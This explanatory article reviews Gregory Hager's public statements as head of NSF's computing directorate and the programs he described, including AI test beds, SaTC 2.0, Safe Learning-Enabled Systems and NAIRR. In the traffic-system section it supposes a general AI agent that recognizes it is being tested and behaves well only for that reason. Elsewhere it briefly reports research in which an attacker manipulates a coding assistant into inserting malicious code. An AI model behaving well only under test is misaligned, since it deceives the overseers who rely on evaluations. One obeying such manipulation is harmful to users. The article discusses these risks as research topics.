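# Gregory Hager's statements on AI research and governance as head of the NSF computing directorate

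## Hager's office and the record of what he said

Gregory Hager, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, ran the computing directorate of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) from 3 June 2024 to 9 May 2025. NSF funds basic research in most non-medical fields and is the main federal funder of computer science research. It had a budget of about $9.9 billion in fiscal year 2023 and pays for roughly a quarter of the federally supported basic research at American colleges and universities, according to Wikipedia's *National Science Foundation*.

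NSF splits its work among directorates, each covering a broad area of science. Hager led the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE), which funds most academic computing research in the United States and also pays for supercomputers and networks that the other sciences use. The head of a directorate has the title of assistant director, and the assistant director for CISE is in charge of a budget of about a billion dollars a year.

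Hager arrived seven months after President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which gave NSF several tasks. He left in the fourth month of President Trump's second term. Most of his surviving public statements on AI from those eleven months are in short signed letters at the top of a newsletter for researchers.

### What an assistant director decides

Hager "oversees all of CISE's activities", according to NSF's *Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS) Office Hours*, the notice for a public question session. In practice, that means overseeing which lines of research CISE invites proposals on, how it describes them to applicants, and how much money it seeks for each.

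NSF employees called program officers run the individual programs and make funding decisions based on outside reviews, so the head of the directorate does not choose every award. There are also too many proposals for one person to read. Payton (2019), in *Computer & Information Science & Engineering (CISE)*, counted 8,723 proposals, 390 review panels and 1,819 awards in fiscal 2017, a success rate of 21%. NSF (2026) has since given program officers more say over how many reviews they need.

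The assistant director can't freely set the directorate's total budget either. For fiscal 2025, NSF asked Congress for $1,067.6 million for its Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE), 3.1% more than in 2023. About $369 million of that was for AI, up from $344 million. The request also included $30 million for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a program to give researchers and teachers computing time, data and models, and $75 million for cybersecurity research, the same as before. These categories overlap, so their amounts can't be added together. NSF sent the request to Congress before Hager started work, and he spent his year explaining plans that other people had made, using money that Congress had not yet approved.

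NSF can pay people to study a problem or to build the equipment for studying it, but it does not regulate. It cannot license an AI model, set safety rules for a company or fine anyone. Even under the executive order, NSF's role was to provide funding. The order directed the agency to make sure that researchers had "testing environments, such as test beds", and NSF responded by offering planning grants.

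As assistant director for CISE, Hager was also due to co-chair the subcommittee behind the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), through which more than 20 federal departments, agencies and offices coordinate their spending on computing research. He delegated that role to his deputy, Joydip Kundu, from 22 July 2024, seven weeks after he started (NITRD, 2024). NSF's lead on AI policy was Tess deBlanc-Knowles, appointed in the director's office to handle AI issues and carry out the executive order. So when Hager wrote about responsible AI, he was mostly telling researchers what CISE would fund. He was not announcing rules or speaking as the agency's lead on AI policy.

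### Career and term

Hager's research is in robotics, computer vision and medical AI. He is best known for work on the "language of surgery", which uses video and motion data to break an operation down into steps that a computer can recognize and assess. At Johns Hopkins he was the founding director of the Malone Center for Engineering in Healthcare, and by NSF's count he held 39 patents and had helped found four startups. Da Silva (2024), in *A Message from CISE Leadership*, introduced him to readers alongside a profile that credited him with more than 30 years of continuous NSF funding. The profile also listed him as a co-author of a report for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). That report came out in 2016 and looked at how AI might affect areas such as transportation and health care by 2030.

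He also knew the politics of research funding. He served from 2010 to 2017 on the council of the Computing Community Consortium, a group that organizes workshops and papers on where computing research should go next, and chaired the group from 2014 to 2016. Its list of his work includes ten white papers and two formal responses to government requests for comment. They contain much more argument than he produced at NSF, and he wrote them as a professor who didn't represent an agency. Anyone quoting Hager on AI should check whether the quotation dates from before or after June 2024.

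Margaret Martonosi was the last permanent head of CISE before Hager. She was due to start on 1 February 2020, according to Wright (2019) in *Margaret Martonosi Selected as the New AD for CISE!*. She served four years and then went back to a university post, according to her farewell, which the Computing Research Association reprinted in its *NSF CISE Newsletter*. Dilma Da Silva, who led one of CISE's divisions, filled in for nearly six months and handed over to Hager on 3 June, according to her May 2024 *Message from CISE Leadership*.

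Hager's tenure was short by comparison. In *Farewell Message*, Hager (2025) told the community that he was returning to Johns Hopkins and that Ellen Zegura, another division director, would act in his place. Irina Dolinskaya then became deputy assistant director for CISE. By the spring of 2026, Zegura had moved to an AI role in the NSF director's office, and Dolinskaya was signing the directorate's letters alone as its head.

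### The letters

CISE's newsletter carries what NSF calls "monthly updates from CISE leadership". An issue opens with a signed letter from the head of the directorate, followed by funding deadlines, news items, events and often a profile of a researcher. Only the letter counts as Hager's statement. The rest is NSF's, even where it deals with the same program. The two are easy to confuse because they arrive in one email.

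Nine monthly letters signed by Hager have turned up, along with his farewell. He called the earliest, *A Message from CISE Leadership*, his first newsletter as assistant director, which puts it in June 2024. Most of it covers the spring meeting of CISE's advisory committee, a panel of outside researchers. He welcomed a new member, Scott Acton of the University of Virginia, and thanked three who were leaving. He then reported on the committee's fresh look at its 2012 plan for broadening participation in computing and on its work on sustainability. A workshop on the latter had considered how to make computing itself sustainable and how to use computing for sustainability elsewhere. He made no argument about AI, which comes up only below his signature, in notices about NAIRR and about grants to make the AI research community more diverse.

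The monthly letters carry no dates of their own, so the months have to come from their contents. Most are easy:

- **July 2024.** Hager wrote about a new supercomputing center in Texas in that month's *Message from CISE Leadership*. Jean-Charles (2024), in *CCC Weekly Computing News*, covered NSF's announcement of the project on 12 July.
- **August 2024.** The first event listed under the letter on computing and health is on 29 August.
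- **September 2024.** The first event under the letter on AI test beds, sites for trying out AI in realistic conditions, is on 30 September.
- **October 2024.** Hager tied the cybersecurity letter to Cybersecurity Awareness Month, which falls in October, and mentioned that year's Nobel prizes.
- **November 2024.** This is the least certain. The earliest event under the letter on AI education is on 11 December, and a separate year-end letter exists, so November is the natural place for it.
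- **December 2024.** Hager began the letter on a new cybersecurity program with the words "As 2024 ends".
- **March 2025.** In this letter he congratulated Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton on the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. University of Alberta's *Rich Sutton receives the 2024 ACM A.M. Turing Award* (2025) is dated 5 March.
- **April 2025.** Hager wrote in the last monthly letter that news of the NSF director's departure had just come in. He left on 9 May himself.

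No letter for January or February 2025 has turned up. CISE may not have sent any, or copies may exist somewhere that searches don't reach. The administration changed on 20 January, so these are the months when it would be most useful to know what the head of CISE was telling researchers. The missing letters are not evidence of what Hager thought of the change.

### Press releases, the office hour and Congress

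NSF press releases also quote Hager, a sentence or two at a time. When NSF announced his appointment, he spoke of the reach of CISE-funded work, "from the most advanced AI systems" to the security of financial transactions. In September 2024, NSF quoted him on $48 million in awards for widening participation in computing. In March 2025, NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* quoted him praising Barto's research as an example of what foundational work can do. Quotations like these are there to support the announcement, and they are the least substantial part of the record.

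On 19 December 2024, Hager took questions from researchers in an online office hour moderated by Michael Littman, then director of CISE's division for AI and related fields. NSF invited questions about Hager's work at the agency and "his vision for the future of CISE", but ruled out questions about particular proposals. Officials in this post rarely speak with so little scripting, so a transcript would probably be the best part of the record. But no recording or transcript has surfaced, so the session is evidence only that he answered questions in public. No interviews from his term have surfaced either. He may well have given talks at conferences or universities, so the written statements should not be taken for everything he said.

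Hager has testified before Congress, but as a Johns Hopkins professor and co-chair of a White House advisory group, not as an NSF official. He appeared before the research and technology subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 28 October 2015, during the 114th Congress, although the printed record, *A Review of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD)*, is dated 2017. His advisory group had just reviewed NITRD, whose subcommittee he would briefly co-chair nine years later. Keith Marzullo, who ran NITRD's coordination office, and Edward Seidel, who directed a supercomputing center in Illinois, appeared with him.

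Searches for Hager's name found no congressional testimony from June 2024 to May 2025, though such searches can miss a hearing. Any source that presents his congressional testimony as the view of the head of CISE is mistaken, because he gave it in an earlier decade, before he held that post.

### How to read a signed letter

None of the CISE letters names a drafter, so it is unclear how much of them Hager wrote himself. There are good reasons to think that he had help or at least borrowed material.

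The clearest case of reused wording is the test-bed program. In an unsigned news item in the July 2024 newsletter, NSF described test beds as "a critical infrastructure designed to propel responsible AI research and innovation forward". The September letter, signed by Hager, described them as "critical infrastructure designed to propel responsible AI research forward". This is the press office's sentence without "a" and "and innovation". It shows that Hager was willing to put his name to the phrase "responsible AI research", but is little evidence of what he would have said in his own words. The sign-offs are also house style. Hager hoped month after month that readers would enjoy the newsletter, and Da Silva before him and Zegura after him used nearly the same words.

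The letters also changed with the administration. In the September 2024 press release, Hager said the awards would help "break down systemic barriers in computing education and research". In his April 2025 letter, he described an agency aligning itself with a new administration and no longer mentioned participation. Hager may have changed his mind, but it is much more likely that he was following his employer's new priorities.

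The letters are still decent evidence of what Hager was content to stress in public, because somebody chose a subject each month from everything CISE was doing and he signed the result. Sometimes the choice looks like his own. The August letter, for example, is about computing and health, the field he came from, and no obvious deadline or anniversary explains the timing. The letters are weak evidence of his private opinions, especially where they describe a program that NSF had already announced. They are also poor evidence of what he did not believe, since an official who leaves a topic out of a newsletter for grant applicants may have had no program to advertise.

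A few passages deserve more weight than the others because they are in the first person and raise difficulties, which program announcements seldom do. In the December letter, Hager described the questions he had after reading a National Academies report on AI and the future of work. In the March letter, he wrote about how hard it is for a funding agency to choose between research with a visible payoff and ideas with "no specific result in sight". Staff could have drafted these passages too.

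## What he meant by safe, responsible and trustworthy AI

Hager's letters of September, October and December 2024 deal with whether people can rely on AI and other computer systems. He asked for "safe, secure, and responsible" AI in the September letter and "trustworthy" AI in the December one, but he defined none of these words. NSF uses "trustworthy AI" for AI that is reliable, secure, transparent, accountable and fair. That definition is so broad that the programs Hager applied the words to are a better guide to what he meant.

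### The argument for test beds

Hager began the September letter in NSF's newsletter with the Civic Innovation Challenge, an NSF program that brings researchers together with local officials and companies to work on problems such as transit and natural disasters. Halfway through, he turned to AI as another technology that is changing this kind of work. He argued that AI could do a lot for health care, transportation and the environment, but that people will get the full benefit only if its development is safe, secure and responsible. AI has existed for many years, he wrote, but is now "rapidly moving into use in many new applications". Because researchers find those real uses hard to "measure, understand, and improve on", NSF would invest in AI-ready test beds, where researchers can collect data on them and refine the systems.

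Most of this argument is sound. An AI system that does well on stored data may do badly on a street or in a hospital, and few university researchers can experiment in either setting. The last step is weak. Hager wrote that test beds would help researchers innovate in a way that "ensures public trust in AI technologies", but testing can't ensure trust, because people have good reason to trust a system less if a test finds a serious fault. He also didn't say who would have to act on a bad result, since researchers can publish a fault but can't make a city switch the system off.

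Hager's two examples, transportation decisions and weather models, had already appeared in the program announcement. NSF also listed "risks related to security, safety, privacy and fairness" as things to study in that announcement, while Hager listed only "societal and economic impacts" in his letter.

NSF's formal call for proposals, *Planning Grants to Create Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Ready Test Beds*, returns to the risks and is blunter about them than the newsletter. Hager signed it with Erwin Gianchandani, the head of NSF's technology directorate. "Too often new AI systems are deployed before" anyone can fully evaluate their effects on users, they wrote, and many evaluations use too few samples to tell researchers much about other uses. They wanted each test bed to be a "living lab" where researchers could study harms to individuals and communities and do red-teaming, which means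 attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Staff probably drafted the call, as they do most such documents, but it discusses the risks of AI in more depth than any of the three letters.

### What the test-bed program paid for

Teams could apply for grants of up to $100,000 a year for two years, and had to expand an existing test bed. Universities, nonprofit organizations and Tribal Nations were eligible. Applicants first had to send NSF an outline and receive an email encouraging them to submit a planning proposal, which was due by 13 November 2024. Winners could spend the money on forming a team, collecting pilot data and planning how the test bed would run. NSF did not commit to paying for building anything afterwards.

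The awards came in early August 2025, three months after Hager left. NSF put the total at more than $2 million and described four of the projects:

- Rutgers University would combine AI with a wireless network test bed in West Harlem.
- Cornell University would test AI on working farmland.
- The University of Maryland, Baltimore County would work on disaster response.
- The University of Michigan would upgrade Mcity, its test site for autonomous vehicles, to test self-driving cars and drones.

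Brooks (2025) put the number of winning universities at five in one sentence of *NSF Awards Grants to Universities for AI Test Beds* and at four in another. Neither is likely to be the full count, because $2 million in grants of no more than $200,000 each makes at least ten grants. By then NSF was presenting the program as part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

Test beds stayed among NSF's AI priorities under Hager's successor, according to CPS-VO's *NSF’s AI Agenda Focuses on Collaboration and Reducing Adoption Barriers*. But the only awards found under the program are the planning grants, and two-year grants made in August 2025 can run until the summer of 2027. As far as the record shows, by late 2026 the program had paid for plans and pilot data but not yet for a full AI-ready test bed.

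### Security, and the example of Glaze

Hager devoted most of the October letter to Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC), NSF's main cybersecurity research program. In NSF's newsletter he described security and privacy as "a socio-technical problem", made up of hard engineering questions and "vulnerabilities that arise from human behaviors". Strong encryption doesn't help much, for example, if a caller can talk an employee into giving away a password. In over a decade, SaTC had made more than 3,800 awards worth more than $1 billion in total, an average of roughly $260,000 each.

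Most of his examples had little to do with AI. They included differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics, such as census figures, while revealing very little about any one person, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people show that they know a secret without revealing it. Hager also recalled that researchers in the early 2010s had found serious weaknesses in internet-connected cars, and that the industry improved its security standards as a result.

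Glaze, a tool that helps artists protect their work from AI imitation, is the only example in which AI is the threat. It makes changes to a digital picture that people barely notice but that mislead an AI model about the artist's style. Glaze is an odd fit for a cybersecurity program because the image generator can harm the artist without malfunctioning or being broken into. It is working as its makers intended, so a test of whether it works properly would find nothing wrong. Hager gave Glaze two sentences, one of them about its prizes, and didn't discuss who should decide whether an AI company may copy a style.

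### What SaTC 2.0 changed

In the December letter, Hager announced SaTC 2.0, the successor to SaTC. NSF had been working on it since 2022, well before he arrived. His phrase "richer and interrelated notions of trust" also appears, apart from a hyphen, in NSF's call for proposals, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*.

For this program, NSF defined trust as people's confidence that cyberspace is secure, private and resilient, especially when someone intends harm. One of the program's five broad topics, cybersecurity and AI, covers attacks on AI systems, attackers' use of AI against people and computers, and the use of AI to detect and respond to attacks. NSF capped research grants at $1.2 million, dropped a category for moving research into practice and added one for small projects on special topics. It planned to spend $60 million a year on about 75 awards. Lewis-Burke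 Associates' *Funding Opportunity* (2024) notes that NSF's engineering directorate took part in the previous round but not this one.

Applicants have to describe the malicious intent, threat or other specific risk they are working on. NSF steers proposals about general reliability, with no "malicious or deceptive threats", to its other programs, so this program mostly excludes work on AI systems that fail by accident.

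SaTC 2.0 is still running. NSF updated its listing on 5 October 2026, with expected funding of $60 million and a next target date of 25 January 2027. But NSF stopped accepting education proposals for the program in July 2025 and now points those applicants to other programs. In his October letter, Hager had called the training of security professionals "increasingly vital" and praised a set of practical exercises used at more than 1,100 institutions.

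### Who gets the benefits

The rest of the December letter is about jobs. Hager had been reading *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, a report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government. Congress had requested the report in a defense law. In NSF's newsletter, Hager drew two questions from the report: "How can we ensure its benefits are distributed equitably?" and "How can we create AI systems that are trustworthy?"

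He told his readers that researchers are "uniquely positioned to address many of these challenges". He wrote that they could make AI more transparent and accountable, study how it affects the labor market, and design tools for teaching the next generation.

That is a reasonable answer to the question about trustworthy AI, since somebody has to invent the methods, but a poor one to the question about benefits. Economists can measure who gains and who loses from AI, but employers, investors and legislatures decide most of what happens to the money. Hager didn't mention anyone else who would have to act, though he wrote "many" rather than "all", and people writing to researchers tend to focus on what researchers can do.

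### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF already had a program on AI safety in a narrower and more exact sense. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (SLES, 2023) invited research on systems with machine-learning components, such as self-driving cars and medical software. NSF wanted to prevent wrong predictions and crashes, but also less visible failures, such as a system reporting high confidence in conditions it had never met or "competently achieving unintended objectives", which means doing very well at something nobody wanted.

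Applicants had to say in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and back the claim with mathematical proof or careful experiments. NSF excluded projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate, as well as projects on defense against attackers, which SaTC funds. So NSF's programs treat safety and security as different problems, even though Hager used the two words together.

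NSF's partners in SLES were two philanthropic organizations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the planned $20 million program and listed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Open Philanthropy has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

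In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Most were about robots, vehicles, power grids or the methods behind them, but a Harvard team looked for theoretical assurances that generative AI such as ChatGPT would not stray from its intended behavior. The second and last deadline was 16 January 2024, more than four months before Hager started. The program page, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, is now marked "Archived".

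Other NSF officials did talk about SLES in public. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, said in the announcement of the first awards that the agency considered safety "paramount" to the responsible growth of AI. Littman, the head of CISE's AI division, said in GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* that civil engineers have learned from "a huge history of failed projects", and that this culture "hasn't made it all the way into software". He told Federal News Network that the hard part was keeping software safe while it continues to learn from new data. In FedScoop's *Q&A* he said that researchers wanted to know how generative AI systems work and how to make them more reliable.

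Searches found no statement by Hager about SLES. The program's researchers met at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025, while he was in office. The agenda in the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists Littman as giving NSF's welcome, and Hager appears on neither the agenda nor the list of participants. This is weak evidence about his views, because SLES had stopped taking proposals before he arrived, so he had no call for proposals to advertise, and no letter of his from that February has been found.

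### One traffic system, five different problems

Participants at the Pennsylvania workshop meant several things by "safety". *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) sorts their definitions by whether the danger comes from the state of the system itself, from adversaries, or from the system's interactions with people. Discussing Hager's letters requires a slightly longer list, because he also wrote about who benefits and because there is a further problem he didn't raise.

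In their call for test beds, Hager and Gianchandani named urban transportation as one use of AI. A city might, for example, let an AI system set its traffic signals and suggest routes to drivers.

To judge whether the deployed system is safe, the city needs to know whether it causes crashes or holds up ambulances. The system could also competently achieve an unintended objective. If its goal is to cut average travel time, for example, it might leave one side street on red for ten minutes. A test bed with real traffic should catch that, but it would probably miss rare combinations, such as a failed sensor during an evacuation in the snow. It could also miss effects of scale, because a trial at a few intersections won't show what happens when a whole city follows the same advice. The workshop participants noted that a fleet of vehicles that all make the same mistake does more harm than one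 bad driver.

**Security against attackers.** Somebody might fake a traffic jam by sending false locations from hundreds of phones, so that the system clears a road for them. A red team could try this in a test bed and measure how well the attack works, but the team can't test attacks it hasn't thought of.

To measure public trust, researchers could survey drivers and count how many follow the suggested routes. But drivers can trust a dangerous system or distrust a safe one, so the city would learn about acceptance and very little about risk.

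To help judge whether the system distributes benefits and harms fairly, a test bed could compare travel times, noise and exhaust across neighborhoods. It might show that commuters save four minutes a day because the system sends trucks past a school. Measurements can't settle whether that is acceptable, so the city council has to decide, preferably after hearing from parents at the school.

Controlling a highly capable general model is hardly an issue when a narrow program only times the traffic lights. It becomes one if the city gives the job to a general AI agent that can write code, operate other city systems and follow a plan for weeks. Such a model might recognize that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. It might also have dangerous abilities that routing traffic never requires. A traffic test bed is the wrong tool for detecting either problem, and Hager did not propose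 another.

### The missing questions

In the letters found so far, Hager treated safety as a research problem and did not discuss regulation, licensing or catastrophic risk. A critic could fairly say that he left out the hardest questions: who may put a risky system into use, who can order it stopped, and what to do about a model whose first serious failure would be too big to learn from. Better measurements would help people answer these questions but wouldn't be enough on their own.

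NSF has no regulatory power. "The way that NSF helps this whole ecosystem is providing grants," Littman told GovCIO Media, adding that the agency has no researchers of its own building AI systems. Calling for licensing in a newsletter for grant applicants would therefore have been well outside Hager's job. Research can also lead to rules without the funder asking for them. Hager gave the example of work on car security, which he said had "influenced policy changes within the industry".

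This is a good reply on regulation and licensing, but it is weaker on catastrophic risk, which is a subject for research as well as law. NSF had already taken money for SLES from Open Philanthropy, which counted the program as work on the potential risks of advanced AI. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from it. That makes safety a good subject for government grants. Hager could have told researchers this without proposing any rules, although he could no longer have invited them to apply to SLES.

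## Shared computing and the AI institutes

Researchers who want to study modern AI need computing power, data and models as well as grants, and companies have far more of the first three than universities do. In late 2024, a Stanford University policy brief concluded that no university could build an AI system to match industry's leading ones, according to Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025). A Georgia Tech researcher used up an AI institute's $1,000 monthly ChatGPT budget in one day by switching to a newer version, according to McKenzie (2024), in *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure*. Georgia Tech was spending around $200 million a year on AI-related research, and most universities have much less.

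### Access for whom

Congress defined NAIRR in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* as a system that gives "researchers and students across scientific fields and disciplines" computing power, AI-ready public datasets, educational tools and user support.

AI researchers study the models themselves. To find out why a language model invents facts, for example, they may need its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a computer cluster large enough to run it while they examine its internal computations. Access to only the model's answers isn't enough.

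Other scientists use AI as a tool. A biologist who trains a model on protein structures can often manage with a share of a supercomputer, but needs good data and someone to help with the software. Students need even less computing. Most can learn the basics in a notebook that runs in a web browser, as long as their college has someone to teach the course.

### Hager on the Texas supercomputer

Hager's July 2024 letter is about the second of NSF's big computing projects, the Leadership-Class Computing Facility (LCCF) at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Its main machine, Horizon, combines ordinary processors with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, so scientists can use it for simulations, data analysis and AI. Partners at the Atlanta University Center Consortium and the supercomputing centers in Illinois, Pittsburgh and San Diego would spread the facility's storage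 and computing around the country.

Hager wrote that the LCCF "will indeed support" AI research, but that its "primary mission" is to serve science and engineering more broadly. He mentioned responses to natural disasters and pandemics, where a result that comes a week late may be useless. This is a sensible position, since AI's popularity doesn't make a climate simulation less valuable. But he didn't say how the center would divide Horizon's time between AI researchers and other scientists when both wanted it.

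The AI share could still be large. In a late 2024 NSF article, *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, Bates said Horizon would have 100 times the AI computing capability of Frontera, NSF's largest system at the time. Bates expected the facility to start work in 2026. In September 2026, NSF still wrote that the University of Texas at Austin "will lead" the LCCF.

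### Hager on NAIRR

Searches found Hager discussing NAIRR only in his letter in NSF's newsletter, which probably dates from November 2024. He wrote that the benefits of AI "must reach everyone, everywhere". Most of the letter is about EducateAI, an NSF effort to improve AI teaching for everyone from schoolchildren to adults. Teams with EducateAI grants could use the NAIRR pilot, which, he wrote, "plays a crucial role in developing a diverse and well-trained AI workforce".

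He also described projects at Miami-Dade College and the Education Development Center to help community college students enter AI careers, and one led by Cornell Tech for underserved undergraduates. He made this case for student access without discussing whether AI researchers had enough computing to study the most capable models, although the office that ran the pilot was part of his directorate.

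### How the pilot works

The idea for NAIRR predates Hager's term. Congress set up a task force under a 2020 law, and in January 2023 the task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years, starting with a pilot. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 then gave NSF 90 days to launch the pilot. Katie Antypas, who ran NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, told reporters to expect a "modest" pilot and "a proof-of-concept effort", according to GovCIO Media's *NSF to Launch National AI Research Resource Pilot in January*.

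The pilot opened in January 2024 with 11 federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits. By 2026, NSF counted 13 other agencies and 28 outside partners. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer, and the National Institutes of Health offered biomedical data. NVIDIA pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million in computing, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and AI's effects on society. Anthropic offered access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change.

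Researchers can use open datasets and models without applying, but they have to request computing time and some model access through the pilot's website. A full request requires a three-page proposal. Researchers can name the machine they want or let the pilot's staff choose one. According to the NAIRR Pilot's instructions, reviewers in the early rounds considered whether the project fitted the theme of the call, whether the method was feasible, whether the team was ready to start, and whether the work needed advanced computing.

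Decisions come monthly. If a good proposal needs more time than the chosen machine has left, the staff move it to other machines where they can, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Projects in the early rounds were supposed to finish within six months. From May 2024, awards ran for 12 months, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. By September 2025, the pilot had added a quicker route for small "start-up" requests, answered within two weeks, and "deep partnerships", in which researchers work closely with a company on terms that vary by company (NAIRR Pilot, 2025).

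The NAIRR pilot had made more than 150 awards by late 2024. A pilot slide deck from spring 2025 lists 350 approved projects out of more than 600 requests. NSF reported more than 600 projects and 6,000 students by early 2026, and more than 800 projects by September.

These projects include all three kinds of user. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer to train AI on how proteins such as antibodies interact. Southern Oregon University, which has few computers of its own, used the pilot to teach undergraduates basic machine learning.

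Some of the AI research bears directly on safety. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that an attacker can manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting malicious code into programs that otherwise look normal. Northeastern University is using NAIRR for its National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that will let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. Few university groups could run such models on their own equipment.

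### The case NSF made to Congress

Tess deBlanc-Knowles, NSF's lead on AI policy, described the pilot to the House science committee on 6 February 2024, four months before Hager took office. She said NSF was paying for it out of existing funds, with donations from industry. NSF would initially give priority to "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" and to uses of AI in health, the environment and infrastructure, she said. When asked how Congress should judge the pilot, she cited how many underserved researchers it reached and how varied their projects were.

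McKenzie reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, urged NAIRR to set aside part of its resources for "a small number of big-ticket projects each year", so that researchers would not keep running into limits on computing. This conflicts with making many small awards. A thousand small awards would score very well on deBlanc-Knowles's measures but might leave nobody able to repeat an experiment that a company ran on thousands of GPUs. One award big enough for that could use up the computing time of hundreds of classes and laboratories.

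Committee chair Frank Lucas raised a more immediate problem. The Department of Energy planned to retire Summit that October, less than halfway through the pilot. An official from the laboratory that ran Summit replied that the department had already kept it going past its planned end without extra money and might "lean in once again", but this was too uncertain for researchers planning five-year projects.

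### How the AI institutes work

NAIRR provides computers, while the National AI Research Institutes program funds researchers at large centers that each involve several universities. The two programs overlap in practice. Researchers at one farming institute, for example, used NAIRR computers to train a model that identifies insects, weeds and plant diseases.

Congress requires agencies to choose the institutes by competitive peer review, with reviewers from the public and private sectors, and to avoid needless duplication. An institute must involve public and private partners and support education as well as research. The first award lasts five years, and the institute can apply for five more.

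Congress requires an institute that concentrates on one sector, such as health or agriculture, to include work on the "ethical, societal, safety, and security implications" of using AI in that sector. It did not write that requirement into the clause on institutes for foundational science or for cross-cutting challenges such as trustworthiness. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024) summarizes the rule as if it applied to all the institutes.

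According to NSF AIVO (2025), the organization that connects the institutes, work on diffusion models at the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning in Texas contributed to the image generators Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. NSF has therefore paid for research behind image generators and, through SaTC, for Glaze, which protects artists from them. Funding both is defensible. The law does not explicitly require the Texas institute to consider the artists, but NSF could still ask it to.

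The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) focuses on these questions. NSF announced it in 2023, a year before Hager arrived, with the University of Maryland as the lead institution and funding from NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its researchers study what trust in AI looks like, whether current technical methods deserve it, and which policies can sustain it. They also want to involve communities that have had little say in how companies design AI. This approach to trust is more careful than the one in Hager's September letter.

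The two institutes that NSF announced during Hager's term focus on astronomy. The University of Texas at Austin leads CosmicAI, and Northwestern University leads SkAI. Each gets $20 million over five years, half from NSF and half from the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science. NSF announced them on 18 September 2024. Full proposals had been due that February, according to the Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes in the Astronomical Sciences*, so Hager inherited a competition that was well under way. In his March 2025 letter, he cited the institutes as an example of research with quick effects.

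The astronomy institutes brought the network from 25 institutes to 27, although the National Science and Technology Council still counted 25 in a report dated that November. On 29 July 2025, after Hager had left, NSF announced another $100 million with Capital One and Intel. Two of the five institutes in that round were new: one at Brown University on AI assistants and one at Cornell University on materials. The other three, including the Texas institute, were renewals. Some of the money also went to AIVO. The network then had 29 institutes, with about 1,000 faculty members, students and staff.

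### From pilot to permanent program

NSF planned a two-year NAIRR pilot but has since decided to make it permanent. In September 2025 it invited bids to run a NAIRR Operations Center, and on 1 September 2026 it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations center will coordinate the agencies and companies that supply resources, run the website where researchers apply, and train users.

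Sources disagree about the cost. Tech Brew reported that NSF planned to spend $35 million a year for up to five years, while Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* gives $35 million as the total award. The lower figure is more plausible for a center that mostly coordinates computers owned by others. "Permanent" may also be too strong, since the CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill to establish NAIRR in law, had not passed by September 2025.

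In August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million program for regional AI infrastructure hubs. Each hub would be a group of universities and their partners in one state or region. NSF expects to pick about ten and give each $4 million to $12 million over five years. The grants pay for coordination, technical staff and teaching, but they cannot be spent on computers or cloud time. NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) requires members to raise the money for computers and cloud time from states, companies and donors. The first deadline was 4 November 2026.

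Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that regional partners could pool enough money to reach a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone. That may be true in states with rich universities and technology companies. But regions with few donors will find it hardest to qualify, even though NSF justified the hubs by pointing out that access is "highly uneven" across the country. Planning grants may help such a region write a proposal, but it would still have to find the money for the computers.

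### Whether the pilot meets the need

Donations helped the pilot start quickly and gave it commercial models that NSF could not have built, but companies decide what to offer. OpenAI's credits for safety research, for instance, help researchers test how a model behaves but don't let them inspect its weights. A company could also lose interest, or be reluctant to keep supporting people who publish embarrassing results about its products.

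Public money doesn't guarantee independence either. Brandi Geurkink, who runs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that such programs need safeguards against both government and corporate influence. She had some reason to worry, because the grants NSF canceled starting in April 2025 included some for work on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*.

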